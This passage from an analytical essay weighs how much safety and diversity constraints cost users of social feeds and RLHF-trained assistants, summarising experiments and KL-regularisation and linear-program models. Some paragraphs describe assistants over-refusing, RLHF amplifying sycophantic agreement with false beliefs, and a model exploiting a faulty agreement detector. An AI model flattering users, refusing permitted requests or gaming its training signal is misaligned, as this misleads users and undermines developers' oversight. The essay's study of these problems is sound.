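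A more selective filter probably causes a smaller loss. In a later experiment on X, a language model identified political posts that attacked opponents or supported political violence, and a browser extension changed the feed accordingly. According to The Decoder, filtering these posts reduced engagement only slightly. ScienceBlog adds that participants spent somewhat less time and liked fewer posts overall, but reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see. The overall drop is in the same direction as in the 2022 experiment, which supports the view that the loss is real, but not that it is large.

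### Curiosity and well-being

People may spend time on toxic posts without enjoying them. To separate time spent from enjoyment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans. Participants copied out the text of two practice posts and then named the lowest payment they would accept for copying out 100 more. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, which gave people a reason to name their true minimum. The second practice post was either toxic or milder. One toxic post expressed hatred of Black people, and its milder version expressed hatred of Mondays. The other was a profane insult, softened to "You are very misguided."

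| | Hateful post | Profane post |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share opening the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Change in lowest acceptable payment | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating, toxic version (0–100) | 23.9 | 38.9 |
| Entertainment rating, milder version (0–100) | 35.2 | 33.8 |

Opening the comments earned participants nothing and took time, so curiosity is the most likely motive. Together, the two types of toxic post raised the share of participants who opened them by 6.1 percentage points, from a base of about a third. But after seeing the hateful post, participants wanted more money to read further posts, and they found it less entertaining. For posts like this, lost engagement is a poor measure of lost satisfaction. The profane post is better evidence that constraints carry a cost, since people rated it as more entertaining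 than the polite version and asked for no extra pay. The $0.62 difference stops being significant when the analysis leaves out a pilot group or anyone who misunderstood the instructions. Copying out posts for money is also very different from browsing one's own feed.

The browser experiment also ended with a survey, which found no significant effect on well-being or on what people would pay to keep the extension. Only 384 of the 742 participants could be matched to a survey response, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

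A follow-up found stronger evidence that filtering can leave people worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated in a second survey six weeks later. Some participants had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, and their mental health didn't change, so the loss of posts alone doesn't explain the result.

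The most likely explanation in the data is that people felt cut off. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from peers than from large accounts, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. People can still learn what a friend cares about from an angry post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues suggest platforms could moderate peers more lightly than influencers, or label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them.

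This is probably the best evidence that a safety constraint can reduce something users value, rather than something advertisers value. But it is only one study, and mental health isn't the same as satisfaction with a product. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which changed feeds for longer and with far more people, found no clear effect on general well-being, although its rankers did more than remove toxic posts. The smaller study also doesn't show that unfiltered social media is good for people. In an experiment it cites, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher well-being.

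### Random posts for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest fall in time spent in any of these experiments. Kalra worked with a video app in India that is similar to TikTok and has about 200 million users. The app replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for a random 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. Kalra counted a post as toxic if the app classed it as political and a language classifier scored it as abusive. This definition mostly picks out attacks on India's Muslim minority.

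Over a month, the average person in the random group saw 27% fewer toxic posts but spent 35% less time on the app. They viewed 14% fewer posts, down from 247, so they also spent less time on each one. The effects varied with what people had watched before.

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Toxic posts seen in a month, normal feed | Change with random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 38 | −49% |
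| Average user | 19 | −27% |
| Lowest | 10 | +3 posts |

The group that had seen the most toxic content viewed 23% fewer posts overall. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, its members reported spending more time on other apps. People in the random group were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they came across one. Kalra concludes that tastes are hard to change. In her model, a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by only 0.16%. If tastes are this stable, a platform can't count on users learning to like the content that remains after it adds a constraint.

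The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the fall in toxic exposure mainly to users interested in toxic posts spending less time on the app. The averages suggest a more even split. If the mix of posts had stayed the same, users who viewed 14% fewer posts would also have seen 14% fewer toxic ones, which is about half of the 27% fall. The rest came from a smaller share of toxic posts in the feed. Either way, much of the apparent safety gain comes from people using the app less, and those who went to other apps may have seen similar posts there.

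The 35% is a poor guide to how much viewing time a safety rule must sacrifice, because random delivery also ignores everything the app knew about each person's taste in comedy, music or religion. The average user in the random group saw about 5 fewer toxic posts in a month. The app could have achieved the same reduction by replacing 5 of that user's 247 posts, or 2%, and personalising the rest as before. Even if toxic posts hold far more attention than others, replacing so few seems unlikely to reduce total viewing time by a third. Light viewers of toxic content got a feed that was both duller and more toxic. Kalra's simulations suggest that mixing varied and personalised posts could reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of losing users.

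The experiment does set an upper bound on the loss from some constraints. If a rule allows no more toxic posts on average than the random feed contained, the random feed satisfies it, so the best feed under that rule can't lose more than about 35% of viewing time over a month. A rule that bans toxic posts entirely could in principle reduce viewing time by more, since the random feed would break it.

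### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

The closest equivalent for variety is an experiment at Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user had a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For about half, a model chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others were shown the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

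Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Seen from the other side, a company that switched from personalised to popular suggestions would lose 1 − 1/1.289, or 22%, of streams. The personalised group also listened more narrowly. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where s_c is the share of a person's streams in category c, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only one category scores 0, and someone who splits their listening evenly between two scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. Differences between people grew by 6%, because the model sent each listener to a different niche while the popular list sent everyone of the same age, gender and country to the same ten shows.

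The extra streams came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalised suggestions (0.08 fewer on average), and their listening was about 11% less varied. The more varied option therefore did not reduce streams among existing listeners. It lost streams from people who looked at ten popular shows, found nothing they wanted and moved on. A company trying to build an audience most wants to reach these people, and an average over existing listeners would leave them out.

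The 22% is again an upper limit on the cost of a diversity rule. The popular list produced more varied listening without being designed to, whereas a personalised list that had to cover several categories could have picked the best shows in each for that person. The effects also shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, and some disappeared. A short period of broader or narrower suggestions doesn't seem to change people's habits much, though the experiment couldn't test what years of them would do.

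### Feeds in order of time

Platforms and researchers have also tested feeds ordered roughly by time, and most of these experiments found a clear fall in use.

| Platform and period | Length of test | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| Facebook, 2018 | About 10 days | 3% less time, still falling at the end |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
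| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Engagement 0.06 standard deviations lower (not significant) |

Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures up to 2020. The abstract of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), which reports the 2020 study, confirms that leaving the ranked feed "substantially decreased" the time people spent on both platforms.

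Accounts of the 2018 test conflict. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes a report that people spent more time scrolling because they had to search for something interesting, and so saw more ads. Both accounts could be true if people scrolled longer on each visit but visited less often, though neither shows that this happened. The same report found that people hid 50% more posts. This is better evidence of dissatisfaction than time spent, because hiding a post is a deliberate sign of dislike. It supports the view that users are worse off without ranking.

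This is weak evidence about safety rules, though, because a chronological feed isn't a safe one. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but brought in more posts from untrustworthy sources. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that people with ranked timelines had a slightly lower rate of abusive posts but saw more of them in total, because they saw more posts overall. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the rate was about 8% higher without ranking. With 38% fewer posts, that works out to about a third fewer abusive posts per day. Filtering the ranked feed could remove the same number of abusive posts without losing other posts people wanted.

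The most recent of these experiments also suggests a smaller loss for users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered the index by only 0.06, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

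The difference between 0.14 and 0.06 could be chance, since the two intervals overlap, or it could arise because people keep some of the benefit of ranking after it stops. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who moved to the ranked feed began following new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and kept following them when the algorithm was off. A chronological feed that includes many accounts an algorithm suggested is still partly personalised, so a test that switches ranking off for a few weeks may understate what ranking has added over the years.

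## The view that a well-designed constraint costs little

The largest losses in the experiments so far came from crude changes, such as random posts, chronological order or a filter that hid everything above a toxicity score. A company that wanted to limit the loss would look for the version of each constraint with the smallest one. Two mathematical models show how small that loss can be, one of an assistant trained by reinforcement learning and one of a social network that must show every user several types of post.

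### Training that stays near a starting model

Reinforcement learning on its own tends to narrow a model to a few answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising average reward. Developers usually counter it with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Suppose that, for some prompt, the trained model gives answer y with probability π(y), the starting model gives it with probability π₀(y), and the answer earns reward r(y). Training then maximises

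$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number b is the penalty weight. According to *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most practical implementations use this form of the penalty.

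To find the loss from a constraint, define a third set of probabilities, which raises the starting model's probability for answers with high rewards:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = b ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + b ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes π₀ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = b\ln Z + b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = b \ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$$

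Since a KL divergence is never negative, J is highest when π equals π\*, where it is b ln Z. Any other model, including one that satisfies a constraint, falls short by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$$

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves the same identity as a lemma. It also shows that, for a simple class of models, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between the model's parameters and the best ones. A small move away from the optimum therefore adds very little loss, and a move twice as large adds about four times as much.

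### Halving an output and removing it

Suppose that the optimal model gives some type of answer 10% of the time, and a constraint lowers its share to s. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits answers into correct and incorrect ones and breaks the KL divergence into a part for the balance between the two groups and a part for changes within each group. The same split works for any two types. The parts within each group are zero if the constrained model keeps the relative probabilities there as they were, so the least costly way to meet the constraint is to scale one type down and everything else up in proportion. What remains is

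$$\text{loss} = b\left[s \ln\frac{s}{0.10} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.90}\right]$$

Halving the share to 5% gives 0.05 × ln 0.5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.017, so the loss is 0.017b. Removing the type leaves only the second term, which becomes ln(1/0.90), so the loss is 0.105b, about six times as much.

| Share allowed | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 9% | 0.0006b |
| 5% | 0.017b |
| 1% | 0.071b |
| 0% | 0.105b |

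Removing the last percentage point of unwanted answers lowers satisfaction about 60 times as much as removing the first. A developer who can accept a few unwanted answers, as with flattery or repetitive stories, can therefore avoid most of the loss by stopping short of zero. That doesn't help much with instructions for a weapon, where a 5% rate would be unacceptable. But if a type of answer was already rare, removing it entirely lowers satisfaction only slightly. For a type with a share of 0.1%, the loss is about 0.001b.

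The loss also depends on whether the constraint affects only its target. Suppose a harmless type of answer that resembles the unwanted one has a share of 20%, and a clumsy filter halves both. The unwanted type still falls from 10% to 5%, but the loss rises to 0.061b, almost four times the minimum. This illustrates the claim that over-refusal, rather than safety itself, accounts for much of what users lose.

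The small losses in the table assume that the unwanted answer makes up 10% of the answers to each prompt, not just 10% on average over all prompts. Suppose that one prompt in ten asks for the unwanted thing, and the optimal model provides it 99% of the time on those prompts and never on others. The average share is still about 10%, but removing the answer now causes a loss of b ln(1/0.01) = 4.6b on the affected prompts, or 0.46b averaged over all prompts. Even halving its share causes an average loss of 0.16b. Requests that an assistant must refuse look more like this second case, so the table is a poor guide to refusals. Its numbers fit better where the model already had several acceptable answers.

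### What the loss leaves out

These losses are in units of reward, which has no natural zero, so they can't be expressed directly as a share of the best attainable value, but they can be compared with the gain from training. If training raised J by 5b over the starting model, removing the 10% type would lose about 2% of that gain, and halving it would lose about 0.3%.

A more serious problem is that J counts closeness to the starting model as a benefit, although users don't see it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that in many practical settings people care only about the part without the penalty. Suppose the type in the example had a share of 5% in the starting model and training raised it to 10% because it earns more reward. If all other answers earn the same reward, the formula for π\* implies a reward gap of 0.75b between this type and the others. Halving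 the share then loses 0.05 × 0.75b = 0.037b of reward. Moving closer to the starting model adds 0.021b back to J, which leaves the net loss of 0.017b in the table.

Measured by reward alone, the loss is proportional to the cut in the type's share, even for small cuts, so removing the type loses exactly twice as much as halving it. If the type had been more common in the starting model than in the optimum, lowering its share would raise the reward. The argument for a tiny loss near the optimum therefore applies to the developer's combined objective. It applies to users to the extent that staying near the starting model preserves things they value that the reward doesn't measure, such as fluent or varied writing.

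The reward itself may also be wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states in its full title that the KL penalty "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification", in which the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. The paper also notes that developers often adjust b during training to keep the divergence near a target. A constraint could then change b as well, which the identity doesn't account for.

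### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this mathematics to design a constraint on training. When a user states a false belief, the trained assistant must be no more likely to agree than the starting model was. Among the models that satisfy this constraint, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the unconstrained optimum. By the identity above, this model also reduces J the least.

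They prove that there is only one such model, and that a developer can reach it by ordinary training with a penalty on agreeing answers. If agreement has a share of p in the starting model and would have a share of q after unconstrained training, their formula amounts to

$$\text{penalty} = b \ln \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

and no penalty at all if q is no higher than p. For example, if training would raise agreement from 30% to 50%, a penalty of 0.85b holds it at 30%, and the loss in J is 0.082b. On prompts where training wouldn't increase agreement, the constraint is free.

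Shapira and colleagues tested how often the constraint would bind by collecting 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief, and scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This suggests that in more than half of such cases the constraint would not reduce user satisfaction, at least when training is gentle. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

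Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement is often implicit, for example in the choice of facts, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove which correction is best under ideal conditions, but they leave measuring how much the minimal penalty saves over coarser fixes to future work, so they don't show that the saving is large in a real assistant.

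### Variety on a social network

The model for feeds has no starting model to stay close to. Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, describe a network like Twitter, with posts of T types. User i retweets a post of type t with a fixed probability, p(t, i), every time they see one. Posts reach a feed in two ways:

- An account the user follows retweets something of that type. If user j sees a post and i follows j, the chance that it reaches i is p(t, j) divided by the number of accounts i follows, because people who follow many accounts miss much of what those accounts share.
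- The platform injects it. It can inject at most one unit of posts per user in each round, divided among the types as it likes.

Suppose Ben retweets 10% of the sports posts he sees, and Ana follows only Ben and retweets 20%. Injecting one sports post into Ben's feed gives 0.1 retweets from Ben. Ana then sees 0.1 of a post on average, which adds 0.02 retweets, for a total of 0.12 if nobody follows Ana. Baumann and colleagues add up all such retweets to get c(t, i), the total that results from injecting one unit of type t into user i's feed. The sum is finite because the amount that reaches a user in each round is an average, over the accounts they follow, of what each account saw times its chance of retweeting. Every such chance is below 1, so the largest amount that any one user receives shrinks from round to round.

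Let z(t, i) be the amount of type t that the platform injects for user i, and x(t, i) the amount that i ends up seeing from both sources. The platform then solves

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t,i} c(t,i)\, z(t,i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t z(t,i) \le 1, \quad z(t,i) \ge 0, \quad x(t,i) \ge d$$

The last condition is the diversity rule, which requires every user to see at least d units of every type. Since x is a weighted sum of the injections, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly even when it is very large. Without the diversity rule, the platform spends each user's whole unit on the type with the highest c. With the rule, a solution exists as long as d is at most 1/T, since the platform can inject equal amounts of every type.

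### The bound and its proof

Let m be a number that no user's average retweet probability across the types falls below, and M one that no retweet probability exceeds. Baumann and colleagues prove that

$$\text{cost} \le \min\left\{\, T d \left(1 - \frac{m}{M}\right),\ (T-1)\,d \,\right\}$$

With four types, d = 0.06, and m/M = 0.5, the first expression is 4 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 12% and the second is 3 × 0.06 = 18%, so the rule reduces retweets by at most 12%.

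The second expression is easy to prove. The platform can inject d of every type except the best one and use the remaining 1 − (T − 1)d for the best. It keeps at least that fraction of the retweets it had before, so it loses at most a fraction (T − 1)d of them.

For the first expression, the platform takes advantage of what users already receive from the accounts they follow.

1. It injects only as much as is needed for everyone to see exactly d of each type. A user who follows somebody gets at least Tdm of this in total through retweets, so the platform uses at most Td(1 − m) of that user's unit. For someone who follows nobody, it uses Td.
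2. These posts alone produce at least Tdm retweets per user, because each user sees d of every type and their retweet probabilities add up to at least Tm.
3. The platform spends the rest of each unit on that user's best type. Write E for the best total without the rule, F for the part of E that comes from injecting posts to users who follow somebody, and n for the number of users. Adding up steps 1 to 3 gives at least (1 − Td)E + Tdm(n + F) retweets.
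4. It remains to show that n + F is at least E/M. Imagine raising every retweet probability to M, which can only increase E and F. If the platform then injects 1 − M to users who follow somebody and 1 to the others, everybody sees exactly one post per round, and the total is nM retweets. It follows that (1 − M)F + (E − F) ≤ nM, which rearranges to E ≤ M(n + F).

Substituting this into step 3 leaves at least 1 − Td(1 − m/M) of the original retweets.

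The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose nobody on a platform follows anybody, and every user retweets 10% of posts of their favourite type and 3.33% of posts of each of the other three types, for an average of 5% across the four. A feed of 100 posts of the favourite type gives 10 retweets. A feed with 82 posts of that type and 6 of each other type gives 8.2 + 0.6 = 8.8, a loss of exactly 12%. The theorem shows that no network of followers, however complicated, can make this worst case worse.

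The theorem gives a weaker guarantee on a real platform than in the example. The least active user determines m and the most eager one determines M, so a single user who never retweets brings m down to zero. The bound then becomes (T − 1)d, or 18% in the example. If all users had the same tastes, a tighter bound would apply. It is found by taking, for each less popular type, the share of retweets lost when a post of that type replaces a favourite post, then adding these shares and multiplying the total by d.

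### What 5% or 10% of retweets buys

Baumann and colleagues then solved the program for real networks. Their main dataset covers 7,284 Twitter users in the week after the US Supreme Court struck down Texas abortion restrictions in June 2016. On average, each user followed 258 others in the dataset. An algorithm sorted the 2,000 most common hashtags into four types according to which ones appeared together. Another dataset, from a week of debate on gun control that month, has 3,975 users and five hashtag types.

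| | Abortion | Gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Highest d that is always possible | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| d for 5% of retweets | about 0.03 | about 0.025 |
| d for 10% of retweets | about 0.07 | about 0.04 |
| d for 5%, with much higher retweet probabilities | at least 0.06 | at least 0.045 |
| d for 10%, with much higher retweet probabilities | at least 0.10 | at least 0.07 |

In the abortion data, giving up 5% of retweets guarantees that for every 100 posts the platform injects into a feed, the user sees at least 3 of each type, including any that arrive through retweets. Giving up 10% raises that minimum to about 7. The actual losses were roughly half the 9% and 21% allowed by the worst-case formula, (T − 1)d.

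The lower rows matter because the original probabilities are probably too low. Baumann and colleagues divided a user's retweets by all the posts from accounts that user follows, but few people read all of those posts. They therefore repeated the calculation with the probabilities multiplied by as much as 30. Higher probabilities usually reduce the loss from adding variety, because followers pass more of it on without the platform using its own slots.

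Whether these losses count as small depends on who is judging. They are well below the worst case, and a regulator might find a 5% loss acceptable. But a company that worries about a 0.5% fall in watch time would find 5% enormous. Because the program is linear, giving up 0.5% of retweets would allow a d of at least 0.003, or 3 posts of each type per thousand injected, which few people would notice.

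The types also represent different points of view poorly. In the abortion data, the hashtags "prolife" and "prochoice" were in the same type, and "gop" and "obama" were together in another. A user's feed could satisfy the rule for the first type while showing only posts that oppose abortion. Making sure that everyone sees both sides would probably reduce user satisfaction more, because people's retweet rates are likely to differ more between sides than between these mixed types.

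### Smooth optima and corners

For small changes, the loss in the KL model is near zero and grows with the square of the change, while in the Baumann model it usually grows in proportion to the change.

The difference comes from where the optimum lies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the KL penalty, there is a single best set of probabilities, and that it gives every answer some chance if the starting model does. Moving a little probability from one answer to another at that point changes J by almost nothing, because if a small move raised J noticeably, the point would not be the optimum. In a linear program, the best feed is at a corner, where one type gets every slot. The platform would gain from showing even more of that type, but it has no slots left. Giving one slot to the next-best type therefore loses the full gap between the two types, and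 giving up a second slot loses the same amount again.

A feed that already mixes several topics can also have a smooth optimum. Suppose one topic's videos get 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 minutes of viewing and so on, and another's get 4.6, 4.5, 4.4 and so on. The best ten videos are seven from the first topic and three from the second, totaling 46.4 minutes.

| Videos required from the second topic | Loss (minutes) | Cost |
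|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.9% |

The loss grows as 1, 4, 9 because the last videos chosen from each topic were equally good. Baumann and colleagues use a single average probability for all posts of a type, which leaves out this effect. A platform that chose the best posts of each type would probably lose less on the first few posts than their figures imply.

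An assistant's optimum can also be smooth in theory but close to a corner in practice. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that loss of diversity is "the natural consequence of correctly optimizing" the KL objective in common settings, such as when b is low. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With b = 0.1, the weaker answer keeps a 27% share, so requiring at least 10% has no effect. With b = 0.01, its share falls to 0.005%. Requiring 10% then reduces J by 0.0067, and requiring 20% reduces it by 0.0150. Doubling the requirement therefore makes the loss 2.2 times as large, which is much closer to the doubling expected at a corner than to the fourfold increase expected at a smooth optimum.

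So a constraint lowers user satisfaction only slightly at first if the replacements score almost as well as what they replace. That holds for a varied feed or an assistant with many good answers, but not for a feed with only one topic, and users with such feeds are often the ones a diversity rule is meant to reach. Both models also assume that the company has found the best unconstrained system. If it hasn't, a constraint might raise the score, and production tests of diversified ranking are the best way to find out.

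### Fixed tastes, known probabilities and retweets

In an earlier version of their paper, Baumann and colleagues treat "categories and retweet probabilities as fixed", but real tastes may respond to what people see. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that recommenders can narrow users' interests by repeatedly showing them what they already like. They add that a rule that lowers engagement now may raise it later if it keeps users satisfied and stops creators from leaving. If so, a model with fixed tastes overstates the long-run loss of engagement. But in both Kalra's experiment in India and the Spotify podcast test, habits changed little over a few weeks, so fixed tastes seem a reasonable assumption over that period, though it is untested over several years.

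When tastes are fixed, good timing also does little to reduce the loss. Baumann and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform that varies its mix from round to round can do hardly any better in the long run than one that always injects the same mix. Timing reduced the loss from 10% to 4% in the earlier example because the user enjoyed the second topic on Monday but not on Tuesday.

The model also assumes that the platform has the exact probability of every retweet. An actual recommender has the least data about what it rarely shows. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on past behaviour can systematically underrate niche interests and little-known creators. If a platform estimates that a cooking video is worth 1 minute to a user when it is really worth 4, and the video it replaces is worth 5, it will predict a loss of 4 minutes when the actual loss would be 1. Showing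 the video also corrects the estimate, a benefit the model leaves out because its probabilities are already exact.

*Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (Réda, Rigaux and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for when the system knows how users will respond. It picks a set of items that are both relevant and unlike what the user has seen before. The paper then adds a method that adjusts the balance for each user, with more variety for those who respond well to it. This could reduce the loss in value considerably. Suppose half of all users lose 20% of a slot's value when it goes to another topic, and the other half lose 80%. Giving everyone one such slot in ten loses 5% of the value on average. Giving two in ten to the tolerant half and none to the rest loses 2%, with the same number of varied posts overall. However, this improvement comes from giving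 no varied posts to the people with the narrowest tastes, whereas the guarantee in the Baumann model covers every user. Réda and colleagues had no access to live users, so they tested their approach on predicted responses.

Retweets are a convenient measure because the same number describes both how much a user engages and how far a post spreads. Baumann and colleagues point out that the model could use a separate engagement score for each user and type with little change to the mathematics, but their Twitter results could change a lot. For example, a user might retweet 1% of posts about one topic and read each for 10 seconds, but retweet 0.1% of posts about another and read each for 8 seconds. Replacing a post about the first topic with one about the second would then lose 90% of the retweets but only 20% of the reading time.

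The model could also understate the loss, because users in it never leave. A post the user doesn't like wastes one slot and has no effect on the next. But in the Spotify test, the list of popular podcasts lost some potential listeners altogether. If a dull post early in a feed makes someone close the app, the platform also loses everything that person would have seen afterwards.

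## The view that the apparent cost comes from measuring the wrong thing

Baumann and colleagues counted every retweet, so in their model a fifth sports post is worth as much as the first. But many people, such as someone choosing a film for the evening, will use only one of ten suggestions, and the other nine are worth nothing to them once they have chosen. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* that the usual measure of accuracy ignores this limit on how many suggestions people use, and that a varied list can serve people better while scoring worse on that measure.

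### Many hits or at least one

In their model, a user wants exactly one type of item at any moment, such as one film genre, and wants type t with probability p_t. The recommender knows these probabilities but not the user's current mood. In the simplest case, the user likes each item of the wanted type with probability q and likes nothing else. A list of n items, n_t of them of type t, then has two scores:

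$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t\, n_t\, q, \qquad \text{utility} = 1 - \sum_t p_t (1-q)^{n_t}$$

Accuracy is the average share of the list that the user would like. Utility is the chance that the list contains at least one item they like, which is all that matters to someone who will use only one.

Suppose a list has two slots, and the user wants a comedy with probability 0.7 and a documentary with probability 0.3. Any film of the kind they want pleases them with probability 0.8.

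| List | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Two comedies | 1.12 | 67% |
| One of each | 0.80 | 80% |
| Two documentaries | 0.48 | 29% |

Replacing the second comedy with a documentary lowers accuracy by 29%, which a company tracking accuracy would record as a large loss. But it makes the user more likely to find something to watch. The second comedy helps only when the user wants a comedy, dislikes the first one and likes the second, which happens about 11% of the time. The documentary pleases them 24% of the time.

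Requiring a documentary raises utility only because the company was choosing lists by accuracy. If it chose them by utility, it would pick the mixed list without the requirement.

### When the best list is varied

With two slots, the mixed list gives a better chance of a hit only if q, the chance that the user likes a given film of the right type, is above 2 − 1/p, where p is the probability of the more likely type. In the example, the threshold is 0.57. If the user likes only half the films of the right type, two comedies give them a 52.5% chance of at least one hit, and one film of each type gives them a 50% chance.

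Longer lists favour variety because each further comedy adds less. After n_t items of type t, the next one adds p_t q(1 − q)^{n_t} to the chance of a hit. The recommender should add comedies until the next one would add less than the first documentary, and then add both genres at about the same rate. Comedies stay ahead by roughly

$$\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln\left(1/(1-q)\right)}$$

items however long the list becomes, so their lead shrinks as a share of the list. Peng and colleagues prove that the most accurate list contains only the likeliest type, while the list with the highest utility approaches equal shares of every type, even if the user wants some types much more often than others.

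Real lists are short, though, and the lead can be longer than the list. These are the best lists of ten for the same user at different values of q:

| Chance that a film of the wanted kind pleases | Best list (comedies, documentaries) | Chance of a hit, all comedies | Chance of a hit, best list | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5, 5 | 70.0% | 99.97% | 29% |
| 50% | 6, 4 | 69.9% | 97.0% | 23% |
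| 20% | 7, 3 | 62.5% | 70.0% | 17% |
| 10% | 9, 1 | 45.6% | 45.9% | 6% |
| 5% | 10, 0 | 28.1% | 28.1% | 0% |

The argument for variety is strong when a service's suggestions usually please people who are in the right mood for them. If even those people like only one item in twenty, the argument gives no reason to vary a list of ten.

In Peng and colleagues' model, accuracy and utility disagree most when a service has many good items of each type. The chance that an item pleases the user falls with its rank within its type, at a rate α, so a lower α means more good items. If the two genres are equally good, a long list chosen for accuracy has 84% comedies when α is 0.5 and 70% when α is 1. Above 1, accuracy and utility favour the same mix, but good items run out so quickly that even an endless list would contain only a limited number the user likes.

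Types of item can also differ in how likely they are to satisfy the people who want them. Shoppers are more likely to buy milk than ice cream, yet shops give ice cream more space. Peng and colleagues attribute this to people having more specific tastes in ice cream. In a long list, the best share for each type is proportional to 1/ln(1/(1 − q_t)), where q_t is the probability that a given item of type t satisfies someone who wants that type. If a given milk satisfies 80% of people who want milk, and a given ice cream satisfies 20% of people who want ice cream, ice cream should get 88% of the shelf.

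So far each film has been either a hit or a miss. The first version of the paper, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), also covers the case where films range from tolerable to superb and the user watches the best one on the list. The right mix then depends on how much better the best films are than the rest.

| Value of films in the wanted genre | Comedies in a long list |
|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 50% |
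| Spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 60% |
| Exponential: better films are steadily rarer, with no maximum | 70% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto with exponent 2): a few films are worth far more than the rest | 84% |

The exponential case reproduces a rule from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, that a list should match the proportions of what the user watches. In the heavy-tailed case, the twentieth comedy might be the one the user loves, so it is worth adding more comedies. Some variety is best in all four cases, but a company would need to know which case applies before setting a quota.

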